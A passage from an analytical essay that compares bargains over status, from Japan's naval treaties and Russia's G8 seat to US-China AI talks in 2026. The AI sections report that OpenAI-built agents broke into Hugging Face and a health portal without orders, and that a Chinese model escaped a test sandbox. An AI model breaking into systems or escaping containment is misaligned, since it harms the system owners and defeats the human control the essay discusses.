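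The timing is a problem for this explanation, because Japan joined the Washington treaty after the first of these humiliations and signed the London treaty after the second. Ward can reply that resentment may build slowly, and Kato Kanji did blame "timid" diplomacy for the Immigration Act. But Ward also accepts that the Great Depression and the invasion of Manchuria arose mostly from causes other than status.

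The events of 1930 to 1934 did much more than the naval ratio to change who governed Japan. The depression of 1930 and 1931 discredited the civilian leaders who had linked naval limits to sound finance. In September 1931 the army seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Young naval and army officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in May 1932, and in 1933 and 1934 Navy Minister Osumi Mineo forced out senior officers who had supported the treaties. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace opposition on the Naval General Staff back through the 1920s, so the opponents had held their views for years before they gained control of policy.

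The war in China also made American naval strength more of a threat to Japan, because Japan was expanding on the mainland against American objections and its navy had more reason to expect a confrontation. In 1934 a Japanese ambassador proposed that Japan recognise American predominance in the eastern Pacific and the United States recognise Japanese predominance in the western Pacific. Equal tonnage alone would not have satisfied this claim to a sphere of influence.

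Public resentment of the ratio was real, but the navy encouraged it. *Return to great power competition* describes the navy's public relations campaign over the treaties, which it stepped up from mid-1933. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, noticed a contradiction in the arguments. Grew (1934) reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that the navy and the press claimed Japan could not defend its shores without parity, while the press and public boasted that the Japanese fleet could already defeat the American one.

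### Parity in principle

Japan proposed a common upper limit, a single tonnage ceiling that every naval power could build up to. Its diplomats said Japan would not use the full allowance. *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* records Foreign Minister Hirota Koki telling the American chargé d'affaires in September 1934 that Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to the British or American one.

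The Japanese ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, made the same point to the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, in November. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister’s Office* (1934), Simon told the Americans that Japan would never build up to the limit, but that agreement on the principle of parity would make "a tremendous difference" in Japan. This is some of the best evidence for the status explanation, because Matsudaira was asking for equality while saying it would not change the size of the fleets.

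However, Simon also reported that Matsudaira doubted his government could accept a binding building programme, and that Japan might need to keep its freedom over types of ship. Tokyo was therefore offering restraint without a binding commitment. Its navy was also starting to design battleships of nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. A government that wanted only recognition could have accepted a binding limit below the common ceiling.

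Matsudaira told the Americans that the Immigration Act was the real cause of Japanese hostility to the ratio. President Franklin Roosevelt called this claim a "smoke screen". The documents support neither man fully, because racial exclusion had strengthened the treaty's opponents, but they had already wanted a larger fleet before Congress passed the act.

Washington refused to grant Japan equality even in principle. The American delegation told the British that if the Japanese went home with anything, the militarists would claim a diplomatic victory. Robert Craigie, a British official, preferred not to appear to be in a common front with the Americans, so that Japanese moderates could still argue for an agreement. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald thought the Japanese wanted mainly to show that their naval delegate, Yamamoto Isoroku, had held out to the end.

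Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan had first asked the other governments to give notice jointly and that they had declined. Hull (1934) replied for the United States in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries with different defensive needs could have equal security without equal armaments.

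On 15 January 1936 Japan walked out of a second London conference. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Davis argued against the common upper limit on fleets. He said that equal security required unequal fleets because distance, coastlines, bases and overseas responsibilities all affected defence. Soviet negotiators later used much the same reasoning against equal missile ceilings. A Japanese spokesman, in a newspaper report held by the New Zealand archive Papers Past, blamed the other powers' refusal "to concede equality to Japan".

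The treaty limits expired at the end of 1936, and full-scale war between Japan and China began the following July. Earlier recognition of parity might have helped men like Kato Tomosaburo defend the limits at home. By 1934 recognition would probably have come too late, because the officers demanding parity had already defeated the moderates and wanted freedom to build. Grew expected Japan to compromise once the United States had built its fleet up to treaty strength, so the collapse of the limits is also evidence against the belief that firmness alone would bring Tokyo back.

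### A seat for a weaker Russia

The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, and Russia inherited its permanent seat on the Security Council and eventually all of its nuclear weapons. The Russian economy shrank by about 40 percent during the 1990s and the government depended on foreign loans, but Russia still wanted the rank of a great power.

The United States offered some of that rank while preparing to enlarge NATO over Russia's objections. At Helsinki in March 1997, President Bill Clinton promised President Boris Yeltsin a larger role in the Group of Seven, the annual summit of leading industrial democracies. Russia took part in almost all of that year's meeting in Denver, and the group became the G8 in 1998. Finance ministers from the original seven continued to meet without Russia, which limited its role in the economic work the group had been created to do.

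NATO and Russia also signed a Founding Act in May 1997 that created a Permanent Joint Council for consultation. The text gave neither side a veto over the other. Kissinger complained that the council would weaken NATO by letting Moscow into its deliberations, but Russia turned out to have little influence. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, and less than two weeks later the alliance began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo despite Russian objections. Moscow suspended its participation in the council.

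The relationship improved after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Larson and Shevchenko, President Vladimir Putin saw a chance to make Russia an equal partner in the war on terrorism. He shared intelligence, accepted American bases in Central Asia and closed Russian facilities in Cuba and Vietnam. In May 2002 a new NATO-Russia Council replaced the old one. Russia now sat as one of twenty countries, instead of facing an alliance that had already agreed its position. But the council worked by consensus, and NATO could still act without it.

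Putin reacted calmly when the Baltic states joined NATO in 2004, but relations worsened over the next four years. The Bush administration had invaded Iraq without Moscow's agreement, and it supported popular movements that brought down governments in Georgia and Ukraine. It also failed to get Congress to exempt Russia permanently from the Jackson-Vanik amendment. By then American presidents routinely granted Russia normal tariffs, so the amendment did little economic harm, but Russians resented remaining under a law aimed at the Soviet Union.

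In April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members, and in August Russia invaded Georgia. After Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014, the other seven members of the G8 excluded it from the group.

### Did empty recognition make matters worse?

Larson and Shevchenko think Washington wasted the opportunity of 2001 by refusing to treat Russia as a partner, let alone an equal. On this reading, a seat without influence can aggravate a grievance, because the weaker state sees at each meeting that the others have already decided. Russia's response to Kosovo supports this, as does the improvement they describe under President Barack Obama, whose more respectful policy brought Russian help with Iran and with supply flights to Afghanistan. However, Obama also cancelled a plan for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic and negotiated a new arms treaty,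 so Moscow received more than respect.

Others give security more weight. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1997 that enlarging NATO would inflame nationalism in Russia, and the political scientist John Mearsheimer later argued that Moscow used force to keep a hostile alliance away from its borders. If they are right, better treatment in the councils would have made little difference while enlargement continued. This explanation does not easily account for Putin's calm response to Baltic membership in 2004, though Russia was weaker then than in 2008.

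Michael McFaul, Obama's ambassador to Moscow, has argued that Putin turned against the West mainly because protests in 2011 and 2012 made him fear for his own rule. Supporters of enlargement add that Russia's neighbours had themselves sought protection. Western governments could offer Russia courtesy and consultation, but Moscow also wanted a say over its neighbours' alliances. Granting that would have meant treating countries outside the bargain, such as Poland or Georgia, as less than fully sovereign.

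The G8 seat and the councils probably made cooperation easier while Moscow wanted it. They did not settle disputes over force and territory, and Russia's exclusion from decisions made those disputes more bitter. It is harder to show that recognition in form only left Russia more hostile than no recognition would have.

### The three cases together

| Case | Material position | What others recognised | What they asked in return | What followed |
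|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922–1936 | Rising, but short of money and behind the US and British navies | A place among the naval powers, with 60 percent of their capital-ship tonnage | Naval limits and respect for the settlement in China and the Pacific | Restraint at sea until 1930, then a demand for parity and withdrawal |
| Soviet Union, 1972–1975 | Rough nuclear parity, but a weaker economy | Equality in a signed declaration | Arms limits and restraint in regional conflicts | Lasting arms limits, but continued rivalry in the Middle East and Africa |
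| Russia, 1991–2014 | Large nuclear arsenal, but economic collapse and then partial recovery | A G8 seat and consultation with NATO | Reform, cooperation and acceptance of NATO enlargement | Periods of cooperation, then war in Georgia and the annexation of Crimea |

The cases differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of recognition. Japan had a depression and political murders, the Soviet Union had a rival in China, and Russia had lost an empire. Their power was also changing in different directions. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* predicts that declining states will seek confrontations to avoid losing rank, while rising ones will be cautious. But Japan became more confrontational as it rose, and Russia used force in Georgia after years of economic growth. The theory can still fit Russia if its leaders compared their country's power with the Soviet Union's,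 but that baseline makes the theory harder to test.

Failed bargains over rank are also easier to find than successful ones, because a state that quietly accepted its place drew less study. Comparing one country with itself over time removes some of these differences. Japan's naval ratio under the treaties improved slightly between 1922 and 1930, and its government kept to the limits. The ratio then stayed the same while Japan's policy reversed, so any explanation of the reversal must also include the depression, the army's war in China and the defeat of the navy's moderates.

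## What standing does China seek in AI governance, and what has it been given?

Chinese officials ask for several things in AI governance that do not fit together easily. They want the United States to treat China as a peer in talks on AI. They also want global AI rules to come from the United Nations and from China's own initiatives, with China as one of the main authors. And they want Washington to end the technology controls that mark China as a rival to be held back. This makes China's claim harder to describe than Japan's, which was for a fleet limit equal to the American one, or Russia's, which was for a say in Western decisions about European security.

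Co-equal standing, meaning that the United States treats China as a peer in setting rules for advanced AI, would give China only part of what it seeks. It could even weaken the United Nations' role, because if the two governments wrote the rules themselves, other countries would have less to decide. Washington could also call China an equal while keeping every export control in place.

### What Chinese officials ask for

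China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, made China's claim to be treated as a peer at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he said that Xi Jinping and President Donald Trump had agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and *duideng*, which can mean reciprocity or equal standing. Chinese media usually translate *duideng* into English as "reciprocity", but the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп* used a word for equality in reporting the same formula later that month.

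American officials also like the word "reciprocity". The White House put "a fair and reciprocal relationship" in the title of its fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the New York dinner that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". In American speeches the word usually refers to trade and means that each country should open its market as much as the other does. Both governments can therefore endorse it without agreeing that they are equals, much as Nixon and Brezhnev endorsed a sentence on unilateral advantage that they understood differently.

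In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, China's plan for global rules. In it, China asserts that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and calls for developing countries to have more influence. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, with American support, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

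The Foreign Ministry presents the talks with Washington as part of this wider plan. Shortly after the September summit, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called them an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In the same answer, he said the United Nations should have the central role.

Washington cannot grant this second form of influence by itself, because that influence depends mostly on how other governments vote. But Washington can limit what UN rules achieve by refusing to take part. At the November 2026 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

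Chinese officials object most bluntly to technology controls. The United States imposed broad restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the 2023 initiative condemns disruption of the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercion. On 1 December 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that new American rules on chips and on remote access to computing power were an attempt to suppress China's AI development and interfere in its normal cooperation with other countries. According to UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*, the spokesperson added that American measures departed from the consensus the two presidents had reached. Beijing therefore treats the controls as both commercially harmful and inconsistent with the respect that Trump has promised.

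### Does Beijing want a two-power arrangement?

Xi Jinping came close to asking for a status concession in June 2013, when he proposed a "new type of great power relations" to President Barack Obama at Sunnylands, an estate in California. Chinese officials defined the phrase as no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation. That November Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, said that Washington wanted to put the idea into practice, but the administration later stopped using the phrase. Chinese officials took mutual respect to cover each side's "core interests", and American officials worried that they would seem to be accepting Chinese claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea. The Nixon administration had kept "equal security" out of the Basic Principles for a similar reason.

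Xi still uses language of this kind. In Shenzhen he told Trump that they had been working out how their countries should get along "as two major countries", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Respect between two great powers differs from joint management of the world, which Chinese leaders have declined when Americans suggested it. In 2009 the economist C. Fred Bergsten and Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former national security adviser, promoted a "G2" of the United States and China. Premier Wen Jiabao publicly called the idea that two countries could manage world affairs baseless and wrong. When Obama visited Beijing that November, Wen told him that China was still a developing country, that it followed an independent foreign policy without alliances, and that all countries should decide world affairs together. Trump revived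 the term in October 2025, before meeting Xi in South Korea, when he announced that "the G2" would convene soon. Beijing did not adopt it, and its spokespeople continued to talk about multilateralism and a multipolar world.

China calls itself a developing country partly for the trade benefits. World Trade Organization members that claim this status can ask for longer deadlines and lighter obligations. In September 2025, however, Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new concessions of this kind in trade negotiations, while Chinese officials insisted that it remained a developing country. If the label mattered only for trade, officials would have had less reason to keep it after giving up new concessions. The label also lets Beijing speak for a large group of states, a form of rank that the United States cannot claim.

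China would put that rank at risk if it were seen to form a G2 with the United States. Many of the governments that supported China's resolution on AI capacity did so because they feared that a few rich countries would control the technology, and they might not see Beijing as their champion if it wrote the rules with Washington. In the 1970s, China itself complained that the superpowers were colluding.

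Public statements are not conclusive, though. Brezhnev disclaimed special rights in public but offered in private to run the world with Nixon, and historians know of the offer only because the archives eventually opened. Xi's conversations with Trump are still secret, apart from what the two governments choose to release.

His conduct does suggest that he wants other powers involved in at least some fields. Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for three-way talks in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists the subjects of their joint statement as UN reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts. The list does not include AI, which Beijing has so far discussed only with Washington. Most plausibly, Chinese leaders want the United States to treat them as equals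 in direct talks but do not want other countries to regard them as one of two managers.

### What Washington has granted

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. The Chinese delegation complained about technology controls, and the meeting produced no agreement. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement applied equally to both countries but included no way to verify compliance.

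Trump has added a great deal of ceremony. He visited Beijing in May 2026, received Xi in Washington in September and went to Shenzhen in November, and the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Around the time of the Beijing summit, Bessent, a cabinet member, publicly called both countries AI superpowers. This was positional recognition, because it placed China in a rank shared only with the United States. But Bessent was describing China's capabilities, and he did not commit Washington to treating China in any particular way.

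Trump greeted Xi at the airport in September, and Xi did the same for Trump in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi's gesture broke nearly five decades of Chinese precedent. China also had a practical motive. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told the newspaper that Trump was Xi's best option for stopping a spiral of new export controls.

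The September summit produced the most specific agreements on AI. The two governments announced a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Bessent suggested that the dialogue could cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

The incident channel needs more than a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the US government broadcaster VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification, and each would probably need technical staff to handle the warnings. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings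 Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Two months later, much of this was still undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The channel treats the two countries identically, but the United States might have had to use it first, because both of the recent break-ins that VOA mentions, at the AI company Hugging Face and at an Australian government health portal, involved agents built with OpenAI's models.

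Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the United States was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

In New York, Bessent gave the administration's fullest public explanation of the dialogue. He said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The administration also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

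Bessent hoped to show how two nations could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". This assigns the responsibilities of leadership to both countries, which is close to the "special responsibility" for peace in the third article of the Basic Principles. It is less formal, because it comes from a speech and China did not sign it. Bessent also avoided the word "equal" and told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests would not always coincide.

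The exchange of testing methods may be more useful to China than the compliment, because it would treat Chinese experts as people Americans could learn from. It would also help each side understand how the other decides that a model is dangerous. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed going further and discussing what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the two governments closer to writing rules together, which neither had agreed to do.

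### Two accounts of the same agreements

The White House and the Chinese government published separate descriptions of the September agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They agree on the substance but use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Xi had agreed to use the new term. Beijing said it respected the American term but kept writing "AI".

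The table compares the two governments' accounts of the September agreement and of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects Washington's use of it |
| Next session after September | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
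| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, discussed in Shenzhen | Humans must take part in any military decision | AI must always remain under human control |

The dispute over the name has no practical effect, but it shows how each government handles a small question of rank. If Xi had adopted Trump's term for the technology, he would have appeared to follow an American lead. Beijing stayed polite by respecting the term, but kept its own name for the dialogue. Diplomats used a similar solution in 1972, when each country came first in its own copy of a joint text.

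The difference over military AI matters more. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not conduct major military operations on its own. VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this. In Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for lasting human control, but does not mention armed forces. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that Washington has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

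Bessent's version would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the White House published the Lima commitment in its account of the meeting, whereas the Shenzhen one depends on the treasury secretary's description in a television interview. Until Beijing confirms it, it is safer to conclude that the presidents discussed human control in general terms and that Washington announced a stricter version.

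### Has the dialogue met?

China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first under those consultations, but the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue and that the two governments had set the next session for 27 November. As of early December, there was no confirmation that the session had taken place.

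The AI talks have gained standing, because a vice premier and a treasury secretary outrank the officials who went to Geneva. But the talks are part of the trade consultations, so the same people negotiate over AI safety, tariffs and farm purchases. Either side could hold up the AI talks to win concessions on trade. The arrangement also leaves military AI to separate channels between the two defence ministries.

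The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour and produced no breakthrough on AI. According to the Chinese account, the presidents promised more cooperation on AI and agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability. The White House had not published its own account when reporters covered the meeting.

### What Washington still withholds

The chip dispute worsened in the same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company concerned is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures,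 but the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips.

Trump recognised that chip limits affect China's standing as well as its supply of computing power. American media reported that he had put off tougher restrictions, and he told reporters he did not think it wise to "insult China just before you get there". But Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, complained that the Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict some of Nvidia's chips. China's Commerce Ministry says Bessent's own department has also sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups and their investors over alleged theft of trade secrets.

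The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Bessent as saying that they have ordered few. If Beijing objected to the controls only because it needed chips, we would expect more orders. The low demand could mean that Beijing objects to being subject to controls at all, but Bessent attributed it to China's effort to build its own chip industry, and Beijing may also not want its companies to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. In December 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, predicted that Chinese buyers would not accept deliberately weakened chips, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025).

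Washington also refuses to give up its claim to first place. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", and Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Pentagon takes a similar position on military power. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, said at a Richard Nixon Foundation event that taking China "exceptionally seriously" was a mark of respect, and he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific.

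Nixon had at least accepted that the Soviet Union could match American missiles, and the Interim Agreement let it keep more launchers than the United States. The chip controls, by contrast, are meant to stop China from catching up. Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Blackwell, a more advanced line of Nvidia chips, in two or three years, once they were no longer the best available. Chinese companies would then get better chips than they can buy now, but American companies would already have newer ones.

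## Could recognising China as an equal in AI work the same way?

The chip controls are meant to keep China behind, so a bargain over rank would start from a different position in 2026 than in 1972. Several other things have also changed.

The Soviet record suggests six conditions under which granting recognition is most likely to gain something in return. The rival should already be roughly equal, both sides should be able to count what they are comparing, and the rival should value this particular recognition. The state granting recognition should ask for something definite in return and be able to keep its word. The governments making the bargain should also control the technology. These conditions and the verdicts in the table are inferences from that record, not an established test.

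| Condition | US and Soviet Union, 1972 | US and China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rough parity exists | Yes, in long-range nuclear forces | No in chips, but China is close in models |
| Both can count and verify it | Launchers yes, warheads no | Chips and data centres in part, capabilities hardly at all |
| The rival values this recognition | Yes, Brezhnev above all | Probably in direct talks, though not as one of two managers of the world |
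| The giver asks for something definite | Yes on weapons, no on conduct elsewhere | Not yet |
| The giver can keep its word | Only in part | Doubtful |
| Governments control the technology | Yes | Only in part |

### Models, chips and computing power

The American lead is largest in chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper in which the American AI company argues for tighter export controls, cites an analysis of company plans in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4 percent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China also cannot mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Another study cited in the paper estimates that the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

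The Huawei figure compares one year's production at two companies. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own and the computing power they rent abroad. It also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. When Anthropic published the eleven-to-one estimate in May 2026, Washington had not adopted the policy it describes.

The gap in models is much smaller. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but calls such estimates uncertain. It says Chinese developers have stayed close partly through gaps in the controls and partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants stricter controls, so it has reason to stress both China's weakness in chips and its progress in models.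 But the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, also judges that China is behind in models and hardware.

A lag in months measures how long one country takes to reach a level the other has already reached, not how widely businesses and armed forces use the models. Anthropic itself treats adoption at home and sales abroad as separate contests in which cheap Chinese models could do well. In the newsletter article *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, before its lead turns into military domination.

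Two incidents in the summer of 2026 suggest that Chinese models are capable at computer security. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the AI company Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. In August another Chinese model, Kimi K3, bypassed the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Neither incident shows whether China or the United States is ahead. Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, which may reflect the restrictions more than the models' ability. A single escape does not show how often Kimi K3 would succeed, or how an American model would have done in the same test.

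It is also unclear what parity in AI would consist of. Nuclear deterrence has a threshold, the ability to retaliate after a first strike, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, describes one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which each power could sabotage the other's data centres if the other tried to dominate the world with AI. If the threat worked, the United States and China might have a kind of strategic parity despite their unequal chips. But a government would have to know that its rival was close to dominance and strike in time, and it could be less sure of doing either than of its missile submarines surviving a first strike.

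On current evidence, China is close enough to contest first place in AI but has not reached it. Wohlforth's work on status suggests that states are most likely to clash over rank when they are nearly level. Research on technology races reviewed by Hatz also finds that races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Anthropic concludes that the United States should widen its lead. A wider lead would make the ranking clearer, but it would also remove the factual basis for calling China an equal.

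### What the two governments could count

In 1972 American satellites could count Soviet missile silos. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Washington and Moscow verified some of their arms treaties with satellites, and presumably spies, without sending inspectors. The warheads inside the missiles were harder to count, and the Interim Agreement did not limit them.

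AI capabilities are more like the warheads. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express), the policy writer Aditya Sinha observes that a data centre training a more powerful model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes from the outside. He compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where the parties could not detect them from a distance.

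*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) makes a similar point about inspections. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, they used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. AI has no comparable instrument. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence of danger that all experts would accept.

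Baker is more hopeful about verifying how developers train models, as long as training needs thousands of specialised chips. Built-in mechanisms could record how the chips were used, and inspectors could check the chips for tampering. Baker thinks the difficulties would be no worse than the ones nuclear negotiators overcame, provided that governments first develop inspection methods that protect secrets and build a limited system they can expand. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Beijing have so far announced nothing that would start a limited system for AI.

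If they did start one, chips would probably play the role that launchers played in 1972. A limit on chips would be easier to check than a limit on what models can do, but it would not cover improvements in software. A developer with better training methods could get more out of each permitted chip, much as the United States put more warheads on each permitted missile.

The lack of an agreed measure also makes recognition easier to dispute. When Nixon accepted Soviet parity, anyone could look up the number of launchers on each side. If Trump declared China an equal in AI, critics in Washington could cite the chip figures against him, and Chinese officials would have no agreed count to cite in response.

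### What Beijing wants and what Washington has asked for

Chinese reactions to American talk of slowing AI give some evidence that being left out matters to Beijing. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI endorsed a more moderate pace. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, compared them to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said an AI safety framework without China "is not quite global". Another state newspaper, *Global Times*, complained the same week about technological barriers meant to curb China's development. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes both editorials.

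The first complaint is about membership and the second is about access to technology, so they do not show which matters more. A better test is whether Beijing has accepted worse terms on chips in a negotiation to gain a phrase or a ceremony, and there is no public evidence that it has. In September 2026 it kept its own name for the AI dialogue, but it gave up nothing to do so.

Washington has not yet asked for anything specific enough to test this. Even the warning channel agreed in September has no published definition of an incident. The investor Stephen Wu says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an incident might mean a stolen model, a computer break-in or a market crash. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails", but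 China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

American policy groups have proposed more. The Center for American Progress urged officials to use the September dialogue to discuss loss of control over AI models and ways to moderate the speed of development. The Institute for Progress wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. It would be clear whether officials had prepared guidelines, but "responsible leadership" would be as hard to hold anyone to as the 1972 promise not to seek unilateral advantage.

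### Whose word, and whose technology?

Much of the current relationship between the United States and China depends on Trump and Xi personally. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while they were both in charge. This warm assurance gives little indication of what would happen once either leaves office.

Trump's position at home also weakened when the Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections that month. Yun Sun, who directs the China programme at the Stimson Center in Washington, says in VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) that Congress can complicate the administration's policy through hearings and investigations, though she expects the White House to remain influential. Opposition to treating China as an equal would also come from Trump's own party. According to CBS News' *U.S.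 and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, argued against rushing AI rules into law because the United States would "lose the race to China". In the 1970s a single determined senator turned Congress against the trade terms Nixon had promised Moscow, even though Nixon's position had at first looked stronger than Trump's.

Private companies make the problem harder. As Fujimoto and Benz note, governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas companies are leading that of AI and competing with one another for first place. Nixon could stop the construction of missile launchers by not ordering more, but if Trump promised Xi that American models would undergo a certain test, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to carry it out.

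Washington can still command these companies. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. China's system of developer obligations, security assessments and outside testing gives Beijing similar power over its own firms. But neither government can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published it for anyone to download and modify. And the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not following anyone's orders. A promise between two presidents covers what their officials do and, with effort, what their companies do, but it covers what such agents do only if the companies can control them.

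### Reasons to recognise China

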